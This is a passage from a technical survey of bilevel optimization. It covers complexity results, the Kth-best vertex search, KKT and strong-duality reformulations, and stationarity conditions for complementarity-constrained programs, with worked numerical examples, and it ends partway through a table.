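In the running example, suppose someone claims that the leader can achieve 6 or less. The certificate is the basis that leaves out s₁, the slack of y ≤ 2x. This basis gives y = 2x and is feasible for x between 3/7 and 2. The coupling constraint requires x ≤ 25/18, and the claim requires the leader's objective, 13x, to be at most 6. The value x = 3/7 meets all these conditions. The basis that leaves out s₂ does not certify the claim, because it gives y = 6 − x and a leader's objective of 36 − 5x. That is at most 6 only if x ≥ 6, but the follower has no feasible reply when x > 39/7.

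The second step must consider optimal replies other than the one the basis gives. Suppose the follower is indifferent among all y from 0 to 2 and the leader requires y = 1. The problem has a solution, but both basic replies, 0 and 2, violate the leader's constraint. In the pessimistic version, the certificate needs more bases: one to find the worst reply for the leader's objective, and two for each coupling constraint to show that every optimal reply satisfies it.

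Once the right basis is known, only a linear program remains, so all the difficulty lies in choosing the basis. If the follower has 50 replies of the form min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ), there are 2⁵⁰ combinations of tight constraints, or about a million billion. One suitable basis is enough to prove a "yes" answer, but no one knows a comparably short proof that no basis works.

### One leader variable is enough

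Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, proved that bilevel linear optimization is NP-complete even when the leader has only one variable and no constraints, and every variable is between 0 and 1. Plotting the leader's objective against her variable to find the lowest point can be impractical because the curve can have exponentially many bends.

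Their proof packs n yes-or-no decisions into one number θ. The leader writes θ in base 3 using only the digits 0 and 2, and the follower's linear program reads the digits one at a time. If the current number u is below 1/3, he records a 0 and passes 3u on to the next step. If u is at least 2/3, he records a 1 and passes on 3u − 2. For example, θ = 20/27 encodes the decisions 1, 0, 1:

- 20/27 is above 2/3, so he records 1 and passes on 2/9.
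- 2/9 is below 1/3, so he records 0 and passes on 2/3.
- 2/3 counts as the upper third, so he records 1.

A number in the middle third produces a fraction, which a coupling constraint rules out. Sugishita and Carvalho then replace the coupling constraint with a penalty. The follower has to read the digits in order, so his objective must give the first digit more weight than the second, and so on. Sugishita and Carvalho choose weights that work for every θ.

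His program also evaluates a logical formula on the digits. The leader's best value is 1 if some assignment makes the formula true and 0 otherwise, so even an estimate with an error below 1/2 would answer an NP-complete question. Deciding whether a given point is globally optimal is also complete for a hard class, coNP, in which every "no" answer has a short proof. A better point proves that the given one is not optimal, but an optimal point may have no short proof that it is optimal.

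Fixing the number of prices makes some pricing problems tractable, but not all. Earlier work showed that toll-setting on a network takes polynomial time if the number of tolls is fixed. Sugishita and Carvalho prove that when the follower solves a general linear program, setting a single price is NP-complete, even if that price appears in only one coefficient of the follower's objective.

Their work also corrects the penalty theorem of Henke and colleagues, which replaces coupling constraints with a penalty κε for violating them. For the theorem to hold, the original problem must have a solution and the penalized problem must be bounded. Let the leader minimize x with the coupling constraint y ≥ 0, and let the follower minimize y subject to y ≥ −1 and y ≥ x. The optimum is (0, 0). In the penalized version, any x below −1 leads to y = −1 and ε = 1, so the leader's objective is x + κ, which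 falls without limit as x decreases, whatever the value of κ. Bounds on all the original variables prevent this.

### Settling for a local optimum

A leader who cannot find the best choice might accept one that no small change would improve. In *On the Complexity of Finding Locally Optimal Solutions in Bilevel Linear Optimization*, Prokopyev and Ralphs (2024) show how far such a choice can be from the best. In their example, the leader maximizes x − 10y, and the follower again replies y = min(x, 1 − x). Her objective is therefore −9x up to x = 1/2 and 11x − 10 after that. At x = 0 it is 0, and any small increase in x lowers it, although x = 1 would give her 1.

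Finding a local optimum is NP-hard too. Prokopyev and Ralphs prove that for any constant c it is NP-hard even to find a leader's decision within distance cⁿ of a local optimum, where n is the number of variables. The proof starts from the question of whether a network contains a set of more than k nodes with no two linked. They build a bilevel problem whose only local optimum is the origin if the answer is no, and whose local optima all lie on a boundary more than 2cⁿ from the origin if the answer is yes. Finding a point within cⁿ of any local optimum therefore answers the question.

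With one leader variable and no coupling constraints, a local optimum is easy to find. Sugishita and Carvalho repeatedly halve the leader's interval, using the slope of her objective on each side of the midpoint to determine which half must contain a local optimum. The bends in her objective occur at fractions whose numerators and denominators have a limited number of digits, so the search takes polynomial time even if there are exponentially many bends. No such search is available with many leader variables, and guaranteeing even a local optimum is then NP-hard.

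### Followers who choose whole numbers

When the follower's variables are integers, the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard. Jeroslow proved this in 1985 for 0-1 variables. In his construction, the leader sets some of the variables in a logical formula and the follower sets the rest. The follower earns 1 if he makes the formula true and 0 otherwise, and the leader wants him to earn 0. Deciding whether she can set her variables so that he cannot make the formula true is the standard Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem.

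If the follower's problem is a linear program, its dual multipliers prove that his reply is optimal. If he must choose integers, the linear programming dual can leave a gap between its objective value and that of his best reply. Even given the leader's best decision and the follower's reply, there may then be no quick way to check that the reply is optimal.

The corresponding result for general integers took another four decades. Sugishita and Carvalho (2026) proved it in *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming* by showing that if an optimal solution exists, at least one is short enough to write down. They also worked out how hard the problem is when some part of it has a fixed size. In the table, each column heading gives the type of both players' variables.

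| What is fixed | Continuous | Nonnegative integers | 0-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| number of leader variables | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
| number of follower variables | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| number of follower constraints | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| total number of variables | P | P | P |

Fixing the number of integer leader variables doesn't help, because one integer can encode any number of binary digits and a single equation in the follower's problem can extract them. If the leader instead has a fixed number k of variables that are each 0 or 1, there are only 2ᵏ choices, and one can try them all. Each trial still requires solving hard integer programs for the follower, which puts the problem in Δ₂ᵖ, the class of questions answerable in polynomial time given instant answers to NP questions.

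These results limit what an ordinary integer-programming solver can do. The yes-or-no version of a mixed-integer linear program is in NP. If an efficient procedure could turn every bilevel problem with an integer follower into a mixed-integer program of polynomial size, NP would equal Σ₂ᵖ, which most experts consider very unlikely. A solver can still help, but it has to solve a series of problems or one that may be exponentially large. Bolte, Pauwels and Le found that bilevel problems with polynomial functions are at least as hard as those with an integer follower.

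Structure in the follower's problem can make the bilevel problem easier again. If a polynomial-time algorithm solves the follower's integer problem, the bilevel problem is in NP, because the leader's decision and the follower's reply form a certificate that can be checked in polynomial time. Such an algorithm exists when the follower's constraint matrix is totally unimodular, meaning that every square submatrix has determinant −1, 0 or 1. If the data are also integers, every vertex of the feasible set is an integer point, so the follower can solve the problem as a linear program. Shortest-path and assignment problems have totally unimodular constraint matrices.

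### When the follower has few possible replies

If the hard part is choosing the follower's basis, a problem with few bases should be easy. For a continuous linear follower with k variables and m constraints, each vertex of the follower's dual corresponds to a choice of at most k constraints. With 3 variables and 100 constraints, there are at most 161,700 sets of three to try, and each requires solving a linear program for the leader. For fixed k, the number of sets grows as a power of m, so the method runs in polynomial time, as Deng showed in 1998. The problem can also be solved in polynomial time when the number of follower constraints is fixed, because few subsets of them could be tight (only 1,024 for 10 constraints). Ketkov and Prokopyev (2025) study both cases in *A Note on the Complexity of Bilevel Linear Programs in Fixed Dimensions*.

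Polynomial time can still be far too long. With 5 follower variables and 1,000 constraints, the number of sets exceeds 8 trillion.

### When both players want the same thing

Solving the single-level relaxation is enough when there are no coupling constraints and the leader's objective depends on y in the same way as the follower's, up to a positive factor. If the relaxation's optimal y were not a best reply, a better reply for the follower would also improve the leader's objective, which contradicts optimality. The leader's objective may also include any terms in x alone, since these do not affect the follower's choice.

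This argument fails when there are coupling constraints, because the better reply may violate one of them. The problem can then be NP-hard even though both players have the same objective. Suppose the leader in the 3-SAT construction maximizes the sum of the yᵢ, as the follower does, and must satisfy the coupling constraints yᵢ = 0. She then has a feasible choice only if some true-or-false assignment satisfies every clause.

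### Committing to a mixed strategy

In a finite game each player has a finite list of actions, and a table gives both players' payoffs for every combination. The leader may commit to a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each of her actions. The follower knows these probabilities but not the action drawn, and maximizes his expected payoff. He never needs to mix, because his payoff from a mixture is an average of his payoffs from single actions.

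In 2006 Conitzer and Sandholm showed how to find the leader's best commitment with one linear program per follower action. Let pᵢ be the probability of her action i, and let Lᵢⱼ and Fᵢⱼ be the leader's and follower's payoffs when he plays j. For each j, solve

maximize Σᵢ pᵢLᵢⱼ subject to Σᵢ pᵢFᵢⱼ ≥ Σᵢ pᵢFᵢₖ for every other action k, Σᵢ pᵢ = 1 and p ≥ 0.

The constraints ensure that j is a best reply. If no probabilities make j a best reply, that program is infeasible. The leader takes the best solution among the feasible programs.

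In the following game, the leader chooses the row and her payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Up gives the leader more than Down whatever the follower does, so if they move simultaneously, she plays Up, he plays Left, and she earns 2. If she can commit to a single action, she does better with Down, because he then plays Right and she earns 3.

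Now let her play Up with probability p. The follower expects p from Left and 1 − p from Right.

- For Left to be a best reply, p must be at least 1/2. The leader earns 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, which is at most 2, at p = 1.
- For Right to be a best reply, p must be at most 1/2. She earns 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which is at most 3.5, at p = 1/2.

The leader's best commitment is to mix the two rows equally, which earns her 3.5 if the follower chooses Right. But he is then indifferent between Left and Right, and she would earn only 1.5 if he chose Left. She can avoid that risk by playing Up with probability 0.49, which makes him strictly prefer Right and earns her 3.49.

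The method is fast because it has to consider only one reply for each of the follower's actions. The number of cases grows when the leader does not know which of several types of follower she faces, each with his own payoffs. Each linear program must then specify a reply for every type, so 3 actions and 10 types give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. For a fixed number of types, the method still takes polynomial time, but Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the problem is NP-hard when the number of types can grow.

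### Worst cases and typical cases

An NP-hardness proof concerns the hardest instances of a problem, often ones built for the purpose. The follower who reads digits in base 3, for example, has little in common with a driver choosing a road. Unless P = NP, the proof rules out a method that is fast on every instance, but we can't infer from it how long a particular toll network will take to solve.

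NP-hard problems can still be solvable in practice. Knapsack problems are NP-hard too, and solvers routinely handle large ones. Hansen and colleagues solved linear bilevel problems with hundreds of variables in the same year they proved strong NP-hardness. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. On Anjos and Neto's congested toll networks, the cap on tolls and the choice of formulation mattered too.

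## Searching the corners: vertex enumeration

If a linear bilevel problem is feasible and its constraint polyhedron is bounded, at least one vertex of the polyhedron is optimal, so a finite search will find a solution. The oldest methods search either these vertices or the follower's bases.

### The Kth-best algorithm

Bialas and Karwan's Kth-best algorithm, which they described in *Two-Level Linear Programming* (1984), tests vertices in order of their value to the leader, starting with the best. In the version that Beck and colleagues give, it keeps a list of vertices to test and works as follows:

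1. Solve the single-level relaxation with a method that returns a vertex, such as the simplex method, and put that vertex on the list.
2. Take the vertex (x, y) that is best for the leader off the list. Fix x and solve the follower's linear program.
3. If y gives the follower the same objective value as his optimal reply, stop. The vertex (x, y) is optimal.
4. Otherwise, find the vertex's neighbours, which are the vertices that share an edge with it. Add those that are no better for the leader than (x, y), skipping any that are already on the list or have already failed.
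5. If the list is empty, the problem is infeasible. If not, return to step 2.

Step 3 compares objective values because the follower may have several optimal replies, and a solver may return one other than y. The method is called "Kth-best" because the optimal vertex is the Kth best in the ranking.

In the running example, the constraint polyhedron is a pentagon, and the relaxation's optimum is (3, 0), with value 3. The follower would reply to x = 3 with y = 3, so this vertex fails. Its neighbours are (3/7, 6/7), with value 39/7, and (39/7, 3/7), with value 57/7. The algorithm tests (3/7, 6/7) first because it has the better value. The follower's best reply to x = 3/7 is y = 6/7, so this vertex passes and K = 2. The other neighbour stays on the list untested.

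The algorithm detects infeasibility only after testing every vertex. In the house example with the leader's constraint y ≤ 1/2, the polyhedron is a rectangle with vertices (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1/2) and (2, 1/2). The follower would choose y = 1 at both x = 0 and x = 2, so all four vertices fail the test.

### Why the first vertex to pass is optimal

The algorithm can't overlook a better vertex, even though step 4 adds only neighbours. From any vertex v, the simplex method can reach the relaxation's optimum, where the algorithm starts, along edges on which the leader's objective never gets worse. Reversed, this path leads from the starting vertex to v, and the objective never improves along it. So when a vertex on the path fails, step 4 ensures that the next one is on the list or has already failed.

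Suppose the algorithm stops at a vertex w, and another vertex v is strictly better for the leader. Every vertex on the path to v is at least as good as v, and therefore better than w. The algorithm must have tested all of these vertices, including v, before w, and v must have failed the bilevel feasibility test. So no bilevel-feasible vertex is better than w. Since some optimal solution is a vertex, w is optimal.

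### What the search costs

The algorithm has to test every vertex that is better for the leader than the true optimum. It is fast if the relaxation's optimum is close to the true one, and slow if the players' objectives conflict. Suppose the follower chooses y₁, …, yₙ, each between 0 and 1, and wants their sum to be large, while the leader wants it to be small. The follower sets them all to 1 whatever the leader does. The algorithm starts with all zeros, the follower's worst choice, and rejects at least 2ⁿ − 1 vertices before it reaches the right one, which is more than a billion when n = 30.

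Finding the neighbours also takes a lot of computation. At an ordinary vertex in n dimensions, exactly n constraints are tight, and dropping each one gives the n edges leading from it. At a degenerate vertex, more than n constraints are tight, so several bases describe the same vertex, and examining only one basis may miss some neighbours.

The tip of a pyramid with a square base is degenerate. Four sides meet there and four edges lead down from it, but a basis uses only three of the sides, for example the north, east and south ones. Dropping the north side leaves the edge between the east and south sides, and dropping the south side leaves the edge between the north and east sides. Dropping the east side leaves a horizontal line that touches the pyramid only at the tip. So this basis gives only two of the four neighbours. If the algorithm misses the other two, the proof above no longer holds.

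One remedy is to list bases instead of vertices, but this makes the list longer. *A new exact method for linear bilevel problems with multiple objective functions* (Alves and Antunes, 2022) gives a three-variable example in which the algorithm tests four vertices but generates 11 bases, with the optimal vertex appearing three times.

### Run times on random problems

Alves and Antunes also timed the algorithm on 50 random problems, leaving out any that the relaxation already solved. Their follower has two objectives and accepts a reply if no other reply improves one objective without worsening the other. This changes the test in step 3 but not the search. The table compares Kth-best with their own method, which visits only bilevel-feasible vertices.

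| Leader variables, follower variables, constraints | Time limit | Solved by Kth-best | Solved by Alves and Antunes's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| four smaller sizes, up to 5, 20, 10 | 300 s | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 5, 20, 20 | 300 s | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 5, 30, 30 | 600 s | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 5, 40, 40 | 600 s | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 5, 50, 50 | 600 s | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 10, 20, 20 | 900 s | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
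| 10, 50, 50 | 1,800 s | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

These problems are small, and solution times varied widely even among problems of the same size. With 5 leader variables, 10 follower variables and 20 constraints, Kth-best solved one problem in 0.03 seconds after examining 32 bases and another in 19 seconds after 11,764.

Alves and Antunes's method extends a theorem that Fülöp proved in 1993. It replaces the bilevel problem with a linear program that maximizes several objectives: the follower's own objectives, each leader variable xᵢ, and minus the sum of the xᵢ. A feasible point is efficient if no other feasible point is better in one objective and at least as good in the rest. Any change in x makes at least one objective worse, because it lowers some xᵢ or raises their sum. A point is therefore inefficient only if another feasible point with the same x is better in one of the follower's objectives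 and at least as good in the others. This means the efficient points are exactly the bilevel-feasible ones.

Without coupling constraints, the search can get from any bilevel-feasible vertex to any other along bilevel-feasible edges. If it runs out of time, it still has an incumbent, whereas Kth-best has only a bound, the value of the last vertex it tested. In one problem with 30 follower variables, where the leader was maximizing, Kth-best had explored 102,238 bases after ten minutes and its bound was still 3,186. This search found the optimum, 1,478, and proved it optimal in 28 seconds. However, it has to visit every bilevel-feasible vertex, and each leader variable adds an objective, which is why it did worse on the problems with 10 leader and 20 follower variables.

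### When an assumption fails

**If the polyhedron is unbounded**, the relaxation may have no optimal vertex to start from. In the earlier example, the leader maximizes x + y with 0 ≤ x ≤ 2, and the follower chooses his lower limit, y = x. Adding y ≤ 10 as a constraint on the leader gives the relaxation an optimal vertex without changing the follower's replies. The algorithm then rejects (2, 10) and (0, 10) and accepts (2, 2). If the solution had been on the line y = 10, the added bound might have created it, and the original problem might have been unbounded. If the relaxation has an optimal vertex, the algorithm works even on an unbounded polyhedron, because the leader's objective is then bounded on every face.

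When the follower's objective is nonlinear, the algorithm can return a wrong answer without warning. Let x and y both lie between 0 and 2, let the leader minimize y − 2x, and let the follower minimize (y − x/2)². The follower replies with y = x/2, so the leader's objective becomes −3x/2 and her optimum is (2, 1), with value −3. This point is not a corner of the square. The algorithm rejects (2, 0) and (2, 2), then accepts (0, 0), with value 0. *Bilevel problems over polyhedra with extreme point optimal solutions* (Calvete, Galé and colleagues, 2012) proves that when the follower's objective is convex and quadratic, the optimistic optimum is at a vertex of an enlarged polyhedron, so a vertex search would have to use that polyhedron instead.

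**A convex quadratic leader.** Suppose the leader in the house example minimizes (x − 1)² + (y − 1)², the squared distance to (1, 1). The follower still chooses a point on the roof. The closest points on the roof are the midpoints of its two slopes, (1/2, 3/2) and (3/2, 3/2), where the leader's objective is 1/2. At all three corners of the roof it is 1, so searching the vertices can't find the optimum. The relaxation doesn't help either, because its solution is (1, 1), which is not on the roof.

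**A quasiconcave leader.** A function is quasiconcave if its value between two points is never below the smaller of its values at those points. A leader who minimizes such a function does at least as well at one end of a line segment as anywhere between the ends. Alves and Antunes credit Calvete and Galé with proving in 2011 that some vertex is optimal for such a leader, even if the follower has several linear objectives. Calvete and colleagues show that, with coupling constraints and unique replies, the vertex property depends on both players' objectives being quasiconcave. They also give an example in which the property fails because the follower's reply is not unique.

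Even if some vertex is optimal, the Kth-best algorithm may not find it. Let x and y lie between 0 and 1, let the follower minimize y, and let the leader minimize 3s − 2s², where s = x + y. The leader's objective is concave, and therefore quasiconcave. Its value is −2 at (1, 1), 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 at (0, 0). The follower always chooses y = 0, so the optimum is (0, 0). The algorithm starts at (1, 1), which fails because y is not 0, and adds (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the list. It then accepts (1, 0), with value 1. It never adds (0, 0) to the list, because step 4 adds only neighbours that are no better than the current vertex, and (0, 0) is better than both of its neighbours.

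The problem does not arise if the leader's objective is a ratio of two linear functions with a positive denominator, such as cost per unit of output. Along any straight line, such a ratio only rises, only falls or stays constant, so the argument about paths still works. *Solving Linear Fractional Multilevel Programs* (Bhargava, 2014) proposes Kth-best for ratio objectives with any number of levels. Feleke and Kassa (2025) note that, for two levels, the theory behind this use requires the follower's reply to be unique.

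### The dispute over coupling constraints

The Kth-best algorithm can handle coupling constraints without modification. The relaxation includes them, because the optimum may be at a vertex that they create. If the leader in the house example maximizes y subject to y ≤ 3/2, one of her optimal points is (1/2, 3/2), which is a vertex only because of that constraint. The follower's program in step 2 omits them, because he ignores them.

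In *On the definition of linear bilevel programming solution* (2005), Shi, Zhang and Lu called the existing theory unsatisfactory and incomplete, and said that the main challenge was to handle leader's constraints of any linear form. They proposed a new definition of a solution, which they said made a wider class of problems solvable. *An extended Kth-best approach for linear bilevel programming* (2005) adapted the Kth-best algorithm to handle such constraints. In *A Note on the Definition of a Linear Bilevel Programming Solution* (2006), Audet, Haddad and Savard objected that the new definition simply moves the coupling constraints into the follower's problem. They said that it covers only the special case without coupling constraints, and that it accepts points that are infeasible in the original problem.

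The objection is right. The house with the leader's constraint y ≤ 1/2 has no solution, but if the constraint is moved to the follower, the vertex (0, 1/2) passes the test and the leader expects a value of 1/2. So it is worth checking which constraints the follower's program contains when using software or a paper based on the extended method.

### Searching the follower's bases

Candler and Townsley's 1982 method searches the follower's bases instead of the vertices of the whole polyhedron. Kolstad, in *A Review of the Literature on Bi-Level Mathematical Programming*, groups it with Kth-best as an extreme point search. Like Buchheim's certificate, the method works because whether a basis passes the follower's optimality test does not depend on x. Each basis that passes gives a linear program for the leader, which is the relaxation with the constraints that have positive multipliers made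 tight. The best solution over all such bases is optimal.

In the running example only two bases pass, one with y = 2x and the other with y = 6 − x. With y = 2x, the leader's best point is (3/7, 6/7). Let s₁ = 2x − y and s₄ = x + 3y − 3 be the slacks of the two constraints that are tight there. Everywhere in the relaxation, her objective can be written as

x + 6y = (39 − 3s₁ + 13s₄)/7.

Neither slack can be negative, so the leader can get below 39/7 only if s₁ is positive. Any better solution must therefore come from a basis that contains s₁, and the only one left is the basis with y = 6 − x. The best point for that basis is (39/7, 3/7), whose value of 57/7 is higher than 39/7, so (3/7, 6/7) is optimal.

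In larger problems, the same calculation can rule out many bases without solving a linear program for each. If no slack has a negative coefficient, the point is optimal for the relaxation and the search can stop. Each feasible linear program also gives a bilevel-feasible point, so if this search has to stop early, it usually has an incumbent to return, unlike Kth-best.

Which search is faster depends on the problem. If the follower maximizes each yᵢ between 0 and 1, only one basis passes the test, so searching the bases takes a single linear program. With 30 variables, Kth-best would have to reject about a billion vertices on the same problem. But if the follower's replies are min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ), as in the hardness proofs, 2ⁿ bases pass the test.

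## Replacing the follower by optimality conditions

The Kth-best algorithm solves the follower's linear program again for every vertex it tests. The alternative is to write down conditions that y meets exactly when it is a best reply, and add them to the leader's constraints. This gives an ordinary optimization problem with a single decision maker.

### Three ways to write the conditions

Let the follower minimize dᵀy subject to Cx + Dy ≥ b, and let s = Cx + Dy − b be his slacks. By complementary slackness, a feasible y is optimal for him exactly when some multipliers λ satisfy

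Dᵀλ = d, λ ≥ 0, and λᵢsᵢ = 0 for every constraint i.

Together with s ≥ 0, these are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions of his problem. In the **KKT reformulation**, which goes back to Fortuny-Amat and McCarl, the leader chooses x, y and λ subject to these conditions and her own constraints. Because she also chooses y, this gives the optimistic version of the bilevel problem.

The **strong-duality reformulation** keeps Dᵀλ = d and λ ≥ 0 but replaces all the complementarity conditions with one inequality:

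dᵀy ≤ (b − Cx)ᵀλ.

The two are equivalent because, as shown earlier for linear programs, dᵀy − (b − Cx)ᵀλ is the sum of the products λᵢsᵢ, none of which can be negative.

The third version is the value-function condition dᵀy ≤ φ(x). Since φ(x) is also the optimal value of the follower's dual, y meets this condition exactly when some λ meets the strong-duality inequality.

The KKT reformulation multiplies λ by both x and y, whereas the strong-duality version multiplies it only by x. This helps when the leader's variables are 0 or 1. Beck and colleagues show that if λ lies between 0 and a known bound U, the product w = xλ can be replaced exactly by the linear inequalities

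0 ≤ w ≤ Ux and λ − U(1 − x) ≤ w ≤ λ.

The constraints force w = 0 if x = 0 and w = λ if x = 1. The difficulty is finding a valid U.

### The running example

Number the follower's constraints in the order y ≤ 2x, y ≤ 6 − x, −x + 6y ≥ −3, x + 3y ≥ 3. The KKT reformulation keeps the leader's objective x + 6y and all the original constraints, and adds λ ≥ 0 and

λ₁ + λ₂ − 6λ₃ − 3λ₄ = 1,
λ₁(2x − y) = 0,
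λ₂(6 − x − y) = 0,
λ₃(3 − x + 6y) = 0,
λ₄(x + 3y − 3) = 0.

The new conditions exclude (3, 0), the optimum of the relaxation. The first two constraints are slack there, so λ₁ and λ₂ must be zero. That leaves −6λ₃ − 3λ₄ = 1, which no nonnegative λ₃ and λ₄ satisfy.

At the true optimum, (3/7, 6/7), the first and fourth constraints are tight and the other two are slack. So λ₂ = λ₃ = 0 and λ₁ = 1 + 3λ₄, where λ₄ can be any nonnegative number. The set of valid multipliers is therefore unbounded, and includes both (1, 0, 0, 0) and (3001, 0, 0, 1000). At x = 3/7 the follower has only one feasible reply, because one tight constraint stops y from rising and the other stops it from falling, so increases in their multipliers can cancel out.

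This does not change the answer, since λ does not appear in the leader's objective. But it makes multipliers hard to bound, which matters when an integer-programming solver needs a big-M constant for them.

### When the replacement is exact

KKT conditions also exist for nonlinear followers. Let the follower minimize f(x,y) subject to gᵢ(x,y) ≥ 0, where all the functions are differentiable, f is convex in y and each gᵢ is concave in y. With gradients taken with respect to y, the conditions are

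∇f(x,y) = Σᵢ λᵢ∇gᵢ(x,y), λᵢ ≥ 0, gᵢ(x,y) ≥ 0 and λᵢgᵢ(x,y) = 0.

Because the follower's problem is convex, any y that satisfies the optimality conditions is a best reply. If the problem were nonconvex, replies that are not best could also satisfy them. The converse, that every best reply satisfies the conditions for some multipliers, requires a **constraint qualification**, a condition that rules out badly behaved constraints. The usual one for convex problems is **Slater's condition**: at the given x, some y satisfies every constraint strictly, with gᵢ(x,y) > 0 for all i.

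The KKT reformulation does not need Slater's condition when the follower's constraints are linear. In the running example, the condition fails at x = 3/7, where only one y is feasible, but the reformulation is still exact.

Dempe and Dutta (2012), in *Is bilevel programming a special case of a mathematical program with complementarity constraints?*, prove that the bilevel problem and its KKT reformulation have the same global optima if the follower's problem is convex and Slater's condition holds at every x the leader can choose. This is because both problems then allow the same pairs (x, y), and the leader's objective does not depend on the KKT multipliers λ.

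Without Slater's condition, a best reply may have no multipliers, and the reformulation then leaves it out. In one of Dempe and Dutta's examples, the leader minimizes x subject to x ≥ 0, and the follower minimizes y₁ subject to

y₁² − y₂ ≤ x and y₁² + y₂ ≤ 0.

At x = 0 the follower's only feasible reply is (0, 0), so the leader's optimum is 0. The KKT conditions require λ₁ = λ₂ and 1 + 2(λ₁ + λ₂)y₁ = 0, but the second equation cannot hold when y₁ = 0. For positive x, the follower replies with y₁ = −√(x/2), and both multipliers are 1/(4√(x/2)). The reformulation therefore has no optimum, because the leader can get arbitrarily close to 0 but never reach it. The multipliers grow as x approaches 0, from 2.5 at x = 0.02 to 25 at x = 0.0002. A missing optimum of this kind may be the cause when a solver's multipliers keep growing as it converges.

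Their other example is worse because the reformulation has an optimum, but the wrong one. The leader minimizes (x − 1)² + y², and the follower minimizes x²y subject to y² ≤ 0. The follower can only choose y = 0, so the leader should choose x = 1, where her objective is 0. But the KKT conditions include x² + 2λy = 0, which forces x = 0 when y = 0, and her objective there is 1. Writing the follower's constraint as y = 0 fixes the problem because that constraint is linear.

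Another option is the Fritz John conditions, which also attach a multiplier to the follower's objective and need no constraint qualification. Kim, Leyffer and Munson tried this and reported computational difficulties in *MPEC methods for bilevel optimization problems*.

The value-function version avoids the problem because it has no multipliers. According to *A Sensitivity-Based Method for Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2025), it is equivalent to the bilevel problem for both global and local optima. However, φ usually has kinks, even when the follower's problem is well behaved.

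### False local optima

Many solvers for nonlinear problems find only local optima, and the KKT reformulation can have local optima that the bilevel problem does not. This happens in the house example if the follower still chooses the highest point under the roof but the leader now wants x to be as large as possible. Her optimum is x = 2, and the bilevel problem has no other local optimum, because from any smaller x she can move right along the roof.

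At the top of the roof, (1, 2), both slopes are tight, so their multipliers can be any nonnegative λ₂ and λ₃ that add up to 1. If λ₂ = 1 and λ₃ = 0, a small change keeps λ₂ positive, so the left slope stays tight and y = 1 + x. Since y ≤ 3 − x as well, x cannot exceed 1. No small change in x, y and λ improves the leader's objective, so this is a local optimum of the reformulation. To move right, the leader would first have to change the multipliers to λ₂ = 0 and λ₃ = 1, which is not a small change.

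Dempe and Dutta's example of this is nonlinear. The follower chooses the point y closest to (0, −1) in the intersection of two discs of radius 1, centred at (x₁, 1 + x₁) and (−x₂, 1 + x₂). The leader wants y₂ to be large, subject to x ≥ 0 and the coupling constraint y₁y₂ = 0. At x = (0, 0) the discs coincide, and the follower's reply is y = (0, 0). If the leader raises x₁ and x₂ by the same small amount, the reply moves straight up, so x = (0, 0) is not a local optimum. But every such improvement requires the multipliers on the two disc constraints, λ₁ and λ₂, to be equal, while at x = (0, 0) any nonnegative multipliers with λ₁ + λ₂ = 1 are valid. A solver that reaches x = (0, 0) with λ = (1/4, 3/4) therefore finds no better point nearby and stops.

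Both examples have a false optimum even though Slater's condition holds there and the follower's reply is unique. Dempe and Dutta prove that, under Slater's condition, a point is a local optimum of the bilevel problem if it is a local optimum of the reformulation with every valid λ. If the follower's constraints are linear, it is enough to check the vertices of the set of valid λ. In the roof example, the leader can improve on the false optimum when λ is the vertex with λ₃ = 1. In the disc example, this happens only at λ = (1/2, 1/2), which is not a vertex, so checking the vertices alone would miss it.

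### Why ordinary solvers struggle

The KKT reformulation is a mathematical program with complementarity constraints. A nonlinear solver looks for a point that satisfies the KKT conditions of this whole problem, which have their own multipliers in addition to the follower's. The theory behind such solvers assumes a constraint qualification. A standard one is the linear independence condition, which requires the gradients of the tight constraints to be linearly independent. Another is the weaker Mangasarian-Fromovitz condition, which for inequalities requires a direction that, to first order, leads strictly inside every tight constraint.

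The linear independence and Mangasarian–Fromovitz constraint qualifications both fail at every feasible point. A complementarity condition can be written as a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 and ab ≤ 0, where a is a multiplier and b is its slack. At (a, b) = (2, 0), the constraints b ≥ 0 and ab ≤ 0 are tight. Moving strictly inside the first requires raising b, and moving strictly inside the second requires lowering it, so no direction does both. The same argument covers every other feasible point except (0, 0), with a and b swapped where necessary. At (0, 0), the gradient of ab is zero, so no direction satisfies the qualification's requirement for ab ≤ 0. *Constraint qualifications and optimality conditions in bilevel optimization* (Ye, 2019) traces the result to a 1995 paper by Ye and Zhu. The value-function constraint f(x,y) ≤ φ(x) causes the same failure, because no feasible y can satisfy f(x,y) < φ(x).

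This affects sequential quadratic programming, which replaces the constraints with linear approximations at the current point. At a = 1 and b = 0.1, the approximation of ab ≤ 0 is 0.1a + b ≤ 0.1, so a cannot exceed 1. If another constraint requires a ≥ 2, the approximate problem is infeasible, although (2, 0) satisfies all the original constraints. The multipliers may also be unbounded or not exist.

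Nonlinear programming solvers often work on problems with complementarity constraints anyway. Kim and colleagues describe a proof that sequential quadratic programming, one such method, converges quadratically near a well-behaved solution, provided that the approximate problems it solves stay feasible. They consider nonlinear programming methods the most practical approach to these problems.

### Weaker stationarity conditions

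Because the usual theory does not apply, researchers have defined several weaker versions of "stationary", the property a solver checks for before it stops. These versions differ only where a and b are both zero, as when a follower constraint is tight and its multiplier is zero. Let ν₁ and ν₂ be the solver's multipliers for a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0. If there are no other constraints, these are the rates at which the leader's objective changes as a or b rises from zero.

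| Type of stationarity | Requirement when a = b = 0 | Example of (ν₁, ν₂) | Move that improves the leader's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | neither is negative | (1, 1) | none |
| M (Mordukhovich) | both are positive, or at least one is zero | (−2, 0) | raise a |
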